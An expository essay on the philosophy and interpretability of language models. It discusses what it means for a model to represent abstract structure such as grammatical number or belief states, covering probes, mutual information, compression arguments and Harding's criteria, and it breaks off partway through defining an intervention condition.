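# Representations of abstract structure in language models, and whether they are genuine

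## What it means to say that a language model represents something

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. Yet experimenters can recover facts from a trained model's internal states that its input doesn't explicitly state, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural or, in a model trained only on lists of Othello moves, which discs are where on the board. These facts belong to the abstract structure of a sequence, which consists of the variables and relations that shape the sequence but are not items in it. Researchers often say that the model "represents" such facts. Philosophers and cognitive scientists set conditions for using that word, and they disagree over whether language models meet them.

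### One sentence through a model

A language model works on tokens, the whole words or pieces of words that make up its fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as $P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) to make the right token slightly more probable next time. Chat systems such as ChatGPT are then trained further on example conversations and human rankings of answers.

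The fragment "The keys to the cabinet" is a standard test in this literature. The next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys". A rule that made the verb agree with the nearest noun, "cabinet", would give "is". For simplicity, we assume that each of the five words is one token.

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that initially doesn't depend on the surrounding sentence. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. In the transformer, the dominant architecture, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, its attention heads compute a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

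Both parts add their output to a running total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each position has its own stream, which can be tens of thousands of numbers wide in a large model. Every layer takes its input from the stream, so an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one position while processing an input.

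The stream at the second position begins with the embedding of a plural noun, "keys". But the model predicts the verb from the stream at the fifth position, above "cabinet", so something that tracks the grammatical number of "keys" has to move three positions along. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) locates this step in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using Spanish and English sentences. On sentences that test agreement, one attention head in layer 13 adds the subject's number to the last position's stream along a single direction in the space of possible activations. Neurons in later layers respond to that direction by promoting the verb forms that agree. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in pythia-1b, an openly available research model, where a single head also carries the number to the position where the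 model predicts the verb. That circuit explains how the signal gets to that position, but not how the model constructs it.

The last step turns the residual stream at "cabinet" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "are" should be more probable than "is".

### Two senses of the word

In the usual vocabulary of machine learning, the activation at "cabinet" trivially represents the subject's number, since any internal encoding of the input counts as a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend this usage for engineering because it lets researchers describe, compare and manipulate internal states without a theory of what the states are about. It also makes it true by definition that every neural network has representations.

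Cognitive scientists use "representation" in a more demanding sense, which Harding (2023) ties to explanation in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In this sense, claiming that a system represents a property implies that the system would have failed at its task without that representation. From here on, this report uses "representation" in the stronger sense, since "activation" already covers the weaker one. A representation is then an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as information about that thing.

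Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, complained that the weak sense had spread through cognitive science. He was criticising connectionist models, which are neural networks that psychologists offered as theories of mental processes. Psychologists described the internal nodes of these networks as representing things, but Ramsey objected that the nodes only pass activation along, and that nothing in that role is recognisably representational. He suspected a professional motive, because if a theory has to posit representations to count as cognitive, theorists will stretch the word to cover whatever their theory contains. Once the word covers everything that is activated by input and mediates processing, he argued, the representational theory of mind becomes "an utterly vacuous outlook". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the same criticism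 of machine learning.

Ramsey's criticism applies when someone uses a representation to explain why a model behaved as it did, not when engineers use the word as a label. "An intermediate activation led to this output" is true of every output a network produces, so it doesn't explain any particular one. Ramsey argued that a notion so loose that no experiment could count against it is worst for people who believe in representations. He was not denying that representations exist.

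Landau and Keren's main example of shifting between senses of "represent" is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As models grow, different models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, and the hypothesis attributes this to convergence on a single underlying reality. The measurements compare similarities among activations, but the conclusion is about what those activations depict, and Landau and Keren argue that no amount of agreement between two models can settle that question. They also cite a 2026 reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues in which many of the reported effects disappeared after a correction for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

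### An explanation that needs an account of representation

Harding's own illustration is more homely. BERT is a Google language model of 2018 that learned by filling in hidden words rather than by continuing text. Suppose that someone trains it further on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, 10,657 English sentences with labels for grammatical and ungrammatical, and adds a small classifier that turns one of BERT's final activations into a verdict. Suppose also that the system then marks this sentence as ungrammatical:

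> John danced waltzes across the room.

The sentence is fine. A researcher suggests that BERT went wrong because it took "waltzes" for a verb, when here it is a noun. (Harding made the error up as a toy case and does not report BERT making it.)

The suggestion sounds reasonable, because "waltzes" can be a verb, and a second verb straight after "danced" would make the sentence ungrammatical. But the system only outputs a verdict on the whole sentence. It could have given the same verdict because "danced waltzes" is a rare pair of words, without confusing nouns and verbs at all. To favour the researcher's explanation over that one, an experimenter would have to find an internal state that correlates with part of speech across many sentences, show that the verdict depends on it, and show that for "waltzes" this state has the value it normally has for verbs.

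To test each component of the model, Harding proposes changing its activation to indicate a noun, without changing anything else the activation indicates, and checking whether the probability of "grammatical" goes up. If it does not, the explanation fails for that component. The test presupposes a view of what it takes to represent or misrepresent a part of speech. Harding's three criteria, Information, Use and Misrepresentation, are meant to supply that view.

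Harding imagines GPT-3 reading "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answering that the patient was unwell, but answering that the doctor was unwell when "she" is changed to "he". The obvious hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. Engineers who try to remove bias from a model's internal states rely on claims of this form, so they need to know what would make such a claim true.

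None of this assumes that explanations in terms of representations succeed. Harding finds it compelling that current models represent linguistic properties, but accepts that describing models this way might turn out to be misleading. Perhaps we can describe a model as arithmetic on long lists of numbers, or as a mapping from inputs to outputs, but no level of description in between is informative. A sceptic who holds this view still has to explain what the models lack.

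### Vehicles, contents and beliefs

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a street map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the layout of the streets. If BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb in a sentence, the vehicle is some of BERT's activations and the content is that the word is a verb.

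Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, often conflate what a model represents with the parts of it that do the representing. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* traces much of the confusion to the word "feature", which in influential papers sometimes means a direction in activation space and sometimes means the thing in the picture that the direction responds to, such as a dog's snout or a curve. What a model represents and which parts do the representing are separate research questions, and the Gemma result bears mostly on the second.

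One vehicle can also carry several contents, as Harding points out, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Suppose that BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and that the same activations carry both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence. An experimenter who tries to erase number may damage the structure as well. BERT then fails to choose between "waves" and "wave" because of the damaged structure, but the experimenter attributes the failure to the loss of number.

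Representations in the parts of a system also differ from the beliefs of the whole agent. A person's visual system, for example, has states that represent edges and contrasts about which the person has no opinion. Philosophers call such states subpersonal, and they are the subject here. Yetman lists the cognitive map, the feature detector and the parse tree as standard cases, none of which need be conscious. Yetman leaves open whether language models have beliefs, knowledge or understanding. An activation in layer 13 could therefore represent the number of "keys" even if Gemma has no beliefs.

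### Information, in bits

The phrase "carries information" has an exact meaning, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of a variable $Z$ measures how uncertain its value is on average:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

Let $Z$ be the number of the subject in an invented set of 100 sentences, 50 singular and 50 plural. Then $H(Z) = 1$ bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Now suppose that the activation at the last position, $h$, takes only two values, high and low. It is high for 45 of the plural sentences and for 5 of the singular ones, and low for the rest. Anyone who learns that it is high can put 90% on "plural", and anyone who learns that it is low can put 90% on "singular". The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy:

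$$H(Z \mid h) = -(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The mutual information would have been zero if $h$ had been high for 25 sentences of each kind, and one bit if $h$ had separated the two kinds perfectly.

Mutual information is symmetric. Smoke carries information about fire, to use Yetman's example, and fire carries exactly as much about smoke. Likewise, the activation carries 0.53 bits about the subject's grammatical number, so the subject's number carries 0.53 bits about the activation. Nobody would conclude from this that the noun represents the state of the network, so representation requires more than information.

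Mutual information is also a property of the whole collection of activations. A single activation is a constant, and a constant has no mutual information with anything. A high value indicates "plural" only in light of which other sentences have high values and which have low ones. Harding therefore takes the natural vehicle of representation to be the pattern of activations over all the inputs in a task, and treats a single activation as informative only relative to some way of decoding that pattern.

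### What a probe is

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, each with many possible values, so nobody can draw up a table like the one above. Researchers instead train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and gives a probability for each possible label.

To build a probe for grammatical number, an experimenter collects sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, runs each through the model, and records the activation at a chosen layer and position. An algorithm trains the probe on some of these recordings, leaving the model unchanged. It adjusts the probe's weights to lower its cross-entropy loss, which here is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The experimenter then measures the loss on sentences not used in training. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in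 the activation by a weight, add up the results, and convert the sums into probabilities.

The loss has a direct connection to mutual information. A probe's expected loss can never fall below $H(Z \mid h)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(Z)$ gives a floor:

$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - \text{expected loss}$$

If singular and plural are equally common, a probe with a loss of 0.6 bits on new sentences is evidence that the activations carry at least 0.4 bits of information about grammatical number. A high loss could mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is the wrong kind of classifier to extract it.

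A good score shows that a classifier the experimenter built can extract the information from the activation, but not whether the downstream system, the part of the model that turns the activation into an output, uses it. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the activation during processing to see how the output changes.

### Three separate questions

Suppose a probe recovers the grammatical number of "keys" from the activation at "cabinet" almost without error. The training objective rewards only predicting the right next token, which leaves open why training would produce such a state. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the objective that a trained model only predicts tokens, but the objective doesn't guarantee orderly internal variables either.

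Whatever the answer, we still need to say what evidence would show that the state is a representation rather than a by-product that the rest of the model ignores.

A state that passes every such test must still be about something specific. This one might represent that the noun is plural or that there are several objects. With "keys", the two go together, but "scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair.

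## Why predicting text can favour representing abstract structure

The training objective includes no term for grammatical number or any other abstract variable. The usual explanation of why models represent such variables anyway is informal. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on a podcast in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call this intuition natural but not formal in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue more cautiously in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook.

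The compression argument makes this idea more precise. Training minimises log loss, which is the length of the code into which a model could compress a text. When a few hidden variables generate the text, a predictor that tracks them gets a shorter code than one that ignores them, and needs far fewer parameters (a network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights) than one that stores whole sequences. So training should favour networks that track the hidden variables. The link between log loss and code length is a mathematical fact, but the rest of the argument depends on the data, the size of the network and the training algorithm.

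### Log loss as code length

For a language model, as for a probe, the log loss on one prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gave to the right answer. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 after "The keys to the cabinet", and the text does continue with "are", the loss is 0.32 bits. At a probability of 0.1 it would be 3.32 bits. For a whole text, the losses add up:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

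Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns this number into an actual file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. "A" has a probability of 0.45, so its share runs from 0 to 0.45. The encoder then divides that share among the possible second letters, and "I", with a probability of 0.6, gets the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, the encoder writes a seven-digit binary number that identifies the final interval. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the letters.

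The width of the last interval is the product of all the probabilities, and picking out an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ binary digits. The file is therefore at most two bits longer than $L$, and a model with a lower log loss gives a smaller file. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size. The standard program gzip compressed them to 32.3%. Although Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, it also compressed patches of greyscale photographs to less than half their size, which was better than the PNG image format.

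These percentages leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed gigabyte together are over 140 times the size of the original. This is a problem for quick versions of the compression argument. Yetman, for example, moves directly from minimising log loss to finding the shortest description of the data. But the shortest description has to include the model, and log loss doesn't count the parameters, so a network could lower its training loss just as well by storing text word for word.

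Delétang and colleagues mention another way of counting, prequential coding, that avoids the problem. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the next batch of text with the current network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their copies on it. The total file size is the size of the training program plus the sum of the losses on each batch before the network trains on it. Storing old sequences shortens this file only where later text repeats them, whereas tracking a variable that also shapes new text shortens it throughout. This version suits large language models better, since they typically see most of their training text only once or a few times.

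### A walker on a line

Suppose every sequence in an invented language has 21 tokens. The first 20 are each "left" or "right", chosen by a coin toss. The last token gives the final position of a walker who started at 0 and took those steps. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible histories but only 21 possible final positions, from −20 to 20 in steps of two.

No predictor can get below one bit per step, because the steps are random. The last token is predictable, and how well a model predicts it depends on what the model does with the steps. The number of right steps follows a binomial distribution, so a predictor that ignores the steps, but has learned how common each position is, has an average loss of

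$$H = -\sum_{k=0}^{20} \frac{\binom{20}{k}}{2^{20}} \log_2 \frac{\binom{20}{k}}{2^{20}} \approx 3.2 \text{ bits}$$

A predictor that tracks the walker's position has a loss of zero. So does a table that lists all 1,048,576 histories with their final positions, but the tracker only has to store one of at most 21 values at any step and update it by a simple rule. The table also works only for histories it contains. If it were built from 10,000 random training walks, it would cover less than 1% of the possible histories, and its loss on nearly every new walk would be back at 3.2 bits.

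However, a transformer can achieve low loss without tracking the walker's position step by step. At the last step, an attention head could average over all 20 steps at once, which gives the position directly. The compression argument implies only that the position should be available when the model predicts the final token, not that the network represented the position after step 7 and updated it at step 8.

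### Room to memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a transformer can store by training small ones on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorising them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and moving from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for small transformers storing random labels.

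The walker's table takes about 3.4 million bits. That would fit into roughly one million parameters at the higher rate or about four million at the lower rate, which is tiny by current standards. If a network of that size trained on every possible history, log loss would not favour the position over the table. With 40 steps, the position would have only 41 possible values, but there would be 1.1 trillion histories, and the table would need more than a trillion parameters even at the higher rate.

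A language model's training text can be far too large for it to memorise. Morris and colleagues cite a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token. It may well have memorised particular passages, but not most of the text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised up to their capacity, and then memorisation of individual samples fell as the models learned patterns that also applied to other text.

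Those patterns needn't be hidden variables. A model that correctly answers "What is $2^{100}$?" may have stored the answer or worked it out. To separate the two in real text, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a larger one trained on much more data, and count as memorised only what the first model predicts better. Anything both models predict counts as generalisation, including shallow regularities about which words tend to go together.

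A network can also generalise without running out of room to store answers. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. The network first got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general algorithm and got the new ones right too, a late jump that researchers call grokking. It then lost the components that had stored answers.

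The network had room to store its whole training set, so lack of space didn't force the change. Log loss explains little of it either, since the network already got the training answers right. Many training programs shrink the weights slightly at each step, which can favour a compact rule over a large store of memorised answers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising, so the outcome depends on how quickly training produces each solution as well as on which is shorter.

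### Look-up tables and approximate retrieval

Some critics hold that language models work mostly by storage, like a look-up table that pairs inputs with outputs and retrieves an output without working anything out. Yetman finds this view in several well-known papers. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that a language model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to respond coherently to unfamiliar inputs. In 2021, Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using information about how they combine.

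Yetman points out that the 2021 description is ambiguous. It may only mean that models produce text according to the statistics of text, which describes their task and is compatible with any method of performing it. It could also mean that they draw at random from a stored table of combinations. Only this second reading is an alternative to explaining what models do by their representations.

An exact table contains only the answers someone put into it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12. Yetman therefore relies on tests with new inputs. In one, an Othello model continued to make legal moves in parts of the game that its training data had left out. Yetman's other main example is a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick. They gave GPT-3 sixty examples that matched numerical colour codes with colour names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name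 colours from elsewhere. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when they scrambled the pairs at random. GPT-3 might have seen the real pairs in training, so they also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every code a new name but preserved the relations among the colours. GPT-3 scored 36% on this version.

An exact table can't explain the result for the rotated colours, but ruling it out leaves a great many other methods. The score of 36% also isn't high, even allowing for the strict marking, which counted "wine" as wrong if the answer was "dark red".

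Approximate retrieval, a term Yetman takes from Kambhampati, uses a table that groups similar inputs and gives them the same output. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that groups words by their pairs of adjacent letters. The word "kitty" is new to the translator, but it shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator outputs *chaton*. Yetman argues that these groups represent features of the input, which makes approximate retrieval a version of the representational account rather than a rival to it.

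This reply does not settle whether a model represents abstract structure, because the groups in the example only concern spelling. The answer depends on which inputs the table treats as similar. Suppose that a table for the walker retrieves whichever stored history agrees with the new one at the most steps. If the best match differs at one step, the retrieved position is always off by two. Suppose instead that the table groups histories by their number of steps to the right. The retrieved position is then always correct, but the groups are simply the walker's possible positions. Someone who explains a model's success by approximate retrieval still has to say what kind of similarity the retrieval uses, and behaviour alone may not settle that.

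In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared language models to a "blurry JPEG" of all the text on the web. A JPEG discards detail from a photograph and approximates it when someone opens the file. Chiang thinks language models do the same with text, so their output looks new even though they cannot really reason. Yetman accepts the comparison with compression but denies that it is evidence against models having representations, since compression may be how models form them.

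Compression doesn't require abstract variables. Gzip shrinks Wikipedia to 32.3% of its original size without tracking the subjects of sentences, largely by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier occurrences. Delétang and colleagues also used gzip to generate data, treating a continuation as more probable the less it added to the compressed file. Chinchilla shrinks Wikipedia to 8.3%, and if abstract structure explains any of the compression, it would have to explain part of the difference between the two results. Memorisation may also explain part of that difference, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

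### Partial rules and missing distinctions

Heuristics also shorten the code. A predictor that counts only the last ten steps of the walk has a loss of 2.7 bits on the final token, against 3.2 for one that ignores the steps. Counting the last 19 steps lowers the loss to one bit. Each extra step counted improves the prediction a little, which helps because gradient descent, the algorithm that trains these networks, makes many small changes that each tend to lower the loss. But training may also end with a network that has learned only a useful partial rule, and there is evidence that some models rely on large collections of heuristics.

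Some short rules cannot be learned gradually. Suppose the last token gave only whether the number of right steps was even or odd. This rule is simpler to carry out than tracking the position, since the running value is always one of two. Yet a predictor that uses 19 of the 20 steps has a loss of exactly one bit, the same as a predictor that uses none. Because partial progress does not lower the loss, gradient descent may never find the rule. A compression argument based only on the length of the best solution does not account for this difference in how easily the two rules can be learned.

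Training favours only the distinctions that affect prediction. "Left, right" and "right, left" bring the walker to the same place, so a good predictor can treat them alike, even if a person describing the walk would care about the order. If the final token showed only which side of 0 the walker ended up on, the network could also merge positions 4 and 6 by the time it predicted that token. The variables that training favours may therefore be coarser than the ones people use, or may group cases differently.

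### Belief states

According to computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, an ideal predictor must distinguish two histories exactly when they lead to different probabilities for the entire future, even if they lead to the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues used the theory to predict what they would find in a transformer's activations.

They generated training data with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. (The term is technical and doesn't imply that the network believes anything.) When a token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief state $\eta$ into a new one:

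$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator is the total probability of $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Their simplest example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "0 1" knows that the random bit is next, because only one place in the cycle fits. An observer who sees "1 0" can't tell whether the next token is the 0 or the 1 of the cycle. Both should give 0 and 1 equal probability. But if the next token is 0, the observer who saw "0 1" can be certain that another 0 follows, and the one who saw "1 0" can be certain that a 1 follows. A predictor that had treated the two histories alike would lose the information needed for these later predictions.

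In their first main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The network had four layers, 64 numbers in each activation and a context of ten tokens. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief states that can arise in Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. After training, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to the belief states, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. The fractal had emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle, so the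 fitting method hadn't created the pattern by itself.

Mess3 is a limited test because its belief states and next-token probabilities determine each other, so a network that encoded only its next prediction would also have produced the fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The distances between belief states, as recovered from the network, matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had kept distinctions that its next prediction didn't need. However, the whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers.

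Shai and colleagues explain this by the demands of later tokens, as in the example of the two observers. A mathematical result shows that a recurrent network, which carries everything forward in a single state, can predict as well as possible only if that state contains everything in the past that bears on the future. A transformer can go back to the earlier tokens, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, and they offer the corresponding claim about transformers as a hypothesis. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), which builds on their work to interpret attention, credits them with showing that transformers "must" represent the probabilities of all future sequences, a stronger claim than they made. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the task with the three bits perfectly without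 encoding the belief states linearly, so the linear arrangement that training produced is not the only possible solution.

These networks were small, and the processes had at most five hidden states. In a board game, the position determines what can happen next, so it would serve as the belief state. But a list of probabilities with one entry for every possible board would be far longer than any activation, so a network could hold it only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also showed that the information was present but did not test whether the networks used it.

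Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, using six openly available language models with no special training. They prompted each one with 20,000 letters, written in the form "F Q V F", from one of 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear maps recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99.

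A heuristic might have predicted nearly as well. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a predictor could be using only the last three to five letters. To check for this, Balcells and colleagues generated sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, and tried to recover the full process's belief states from the activations these sequences produced. The fit was usually worse than on the real sequences, which suggests that the activations hold more information than a short-range rule would need. But it was still surprisingly good in three of the four families of processes, so a high $R^2$ alone is weaker evidence for belief states than it seems.

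They then changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief state. The predictions shifted towards those that the new belief state implies, especially in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief state didn't shift them towards the same predictions. The models' outputs therefore depend on this part of the activation. However, a belief state includes the probabilities for the next token, which alone could have produced the shift. The experiment doesn't show whether the models use the rest of the belief state, which matters only for tokens further ahead.

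## Harding's three criteria for a representation

The intervention by Balcells and colleagues couldn't show which part of a belief state had changed the models' predictions. Harding describes what an ideal experiment would have to show to establish that a model represents one particular property. No real experiment fully meets her standard, but she means it as a target that experiments approach to different degrees, so the evidence for a representation can be stronger or weaker.

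### A system, a task and a property

Harding starts with a system $S$ that performs a task $D$. The task is a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is, such as log loss. Choosing an activation to study divides the system in two. The upstream system turns an input $s$ into the activation $h(s)$, and the downstream system turns the activation into an output:

$$h(s) = S_{\text{Enc}}(s), \qquad S(s) = S_{\text{Dec}}(h(s))$$

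For "The keys to the cabinet", $h(s)$ could be the residual stream at "cabinet" after layer 13. The layers up to that point are upstream and the later ones are downstream. (The division is cleaner on paper than in a transformer, where attention heads in later layers can still collect information from the stream at "keys".)

The property $Z$ is a set of labels, in this case "singular" and "plural". Each input has a true label distribution $p_Z(s)$. For "The keys to the cabinet", it gives "plural" a probability of 1. For an ambiguous subject such as "The sheep", it might be 50/50. The activations for all the inputs in the task make up the pattern $h(D)$, and Harding proposes three criteria for saying that this pattern represents $Z$:

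- Information: the pattern $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for some input in the task.

### Shea on success and failure

Harding's three criteria are conditions that philosophers of cognitive science already widely endorse, and she looked for ways to test them in language models. She cites Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, published in 2018, as an example of a theory that contains them.

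Shea starts with the behaviour that representations help to explain. In an example that Yetman borrows from him, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An explanation in terms of its nerves and muscles would differ each time. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is and has the goal of reaching it, one explanation covers every case.

Shea calls a robust behaviour of this kind a task function if selection or learning has stabilised it. In a commentary on Shea, Egan states two further conditions for a representation. First, an internal state must have an exploitable relation to features of the environment that matter for the task, either by correlating with them or by sharing their structure, as a map does. Second, the system must process the state according to an algorithm, and this processing must be crucial to performing the task. Whether the representations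 are correct then explains why the behaviour succeeds or fails.

Harding's Information criterion is a version of Shea's correlations. Showing that the Use criterion is met is a first step towards explaining a system's successes. The Misrepresentation criterion is meant to help explain its failures, which are a large part of what people want to understand about language models.

Harding differs from Shea on how the task is determined. Shea's task functions depend on a system's history, but a language model's history is hard to interpret in these terms. Developers train the model to predict text, then train it again with a different objective, and users may then teach it something new with examples in a prompt. It isn't clear whether learning from a prompt stabilises a behaviour in Shea's sense. Harding therefore lets the experimenter stipulate the task, which also lets her postpone the question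 of whether a model's states can be about the world at all.

### Information

Harding says that $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$ if and only if someone can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. A probe's loss sets a lower bound on the mutual information between $h(D)$ and $Z$, so success at a threshold of $\varepsilon$ guarantees at least $H(Z) - \varepsilon$ bits, apart from sampling error in the test.

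The threshold has to suit the task. If 90% of the subjects were singular, $H(Z)$ would be only 0.47 bits. A probe that always gave "singular" a probability of 90%, whatever the activation, would also have a loss of 0.47 bits, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5 without extracting any information.

Shea also requires that a useful correlation hold for a single underlying reason, which excludes coincidences. Harding argues that a successful probe shows this too, since a coincidence in the training examples would not carry over to new ones. The argument holds for coincidences found only in the training examples, but a quirk shared by the whole dataset would carry over.

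### Probes as stand-ins for the downstream system

To find out whether a model uses the information, an experimenter could remove it from $h(s)$, leave everything else in $h(s)$ alone, and see whether the output gets worse. But a single activation carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, so the experimenter first has to choose a decoder. Given a probe $g_Z$, Harding measures the information in one activation by the negative entropy of the probe's prediction:

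$$-H(g_Z(h(s)))$$

If the probe gives "singular" a probability of 99%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. At 50% it is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, and the activation carries as little information as it can relative to that probe. The measure depends only on the probabilities the probe assigns, not on which label is correct, so a probe that gives the wrong label 99% extracts as much information, in this sense, as one that gives the right label 99%.

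The relevant decoder is the one the model itself uses, and nobody knows what it is. Researchers can write down every arithmetic operation that the downstream layers perform, but that description isn't in terms of properties such as number or tense, and it may not include any step that computes a label. If the downstream system consisted of a probe followed by further computation, an experimenter could edit the probe's prediction. In a real network, the same operations handle many properties at once, so there may be no separate prediction to edit.

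Harding uses probes as proxies for the ways the downstream system could decode the property. She writes $\mathcal{G}_{Z,S_{\text{Dec}}}$ for the set of plausible proxies. An intervention counts as removing information available to the model only if it removes that information for every successful probe in this set.

She suggests two constraints on the set. The linearity constraint admits only probes of the form

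$$g_Z(h) = \text{softmax}(W h)$$

where $W$ is a table of weights and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The downstream layers as a whole are far from linear, but there is evidence that networks often decode properties linearly all the same. The size constraint excludes a probe if a strictly smaller one from the same family does at least as well. Activations preserve most of what was in the input, so a large enough probe could work out the subject's number for itself, even if nothing in the downstream system could.

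Both constraints are presumptions that evidence about a particular model can overturn. For example, Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves its task without encoding the belief states linearly. A set of linear probes could miss how it works. Harding treats exactly which probes belong in the set as an open problem. Every later definition refers to this set, so a conclusion about what a model uses is only as reliable as the choice of probes.

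Probes also have a more modest use in helping researchers choose which layers to intervene on. Simple probes often succeed only in a run of middle layers, which makes those layers good choices. A researcher can use a linear probe this way even if they believe the model decodes the property non-linearly.

### Use: the ablate and control conditions

An intervention is a function $a$ that replaces an activation with another list of numbers of the same length. It satisfies the ablate condition for $Z$ if it makes every successful probe in the set less certain:

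$$H(g_Z(a(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s))) \quad \text{for all successful } g_Z \in \mathcal{G}_{Z,S_{\text{Dec}}}$$

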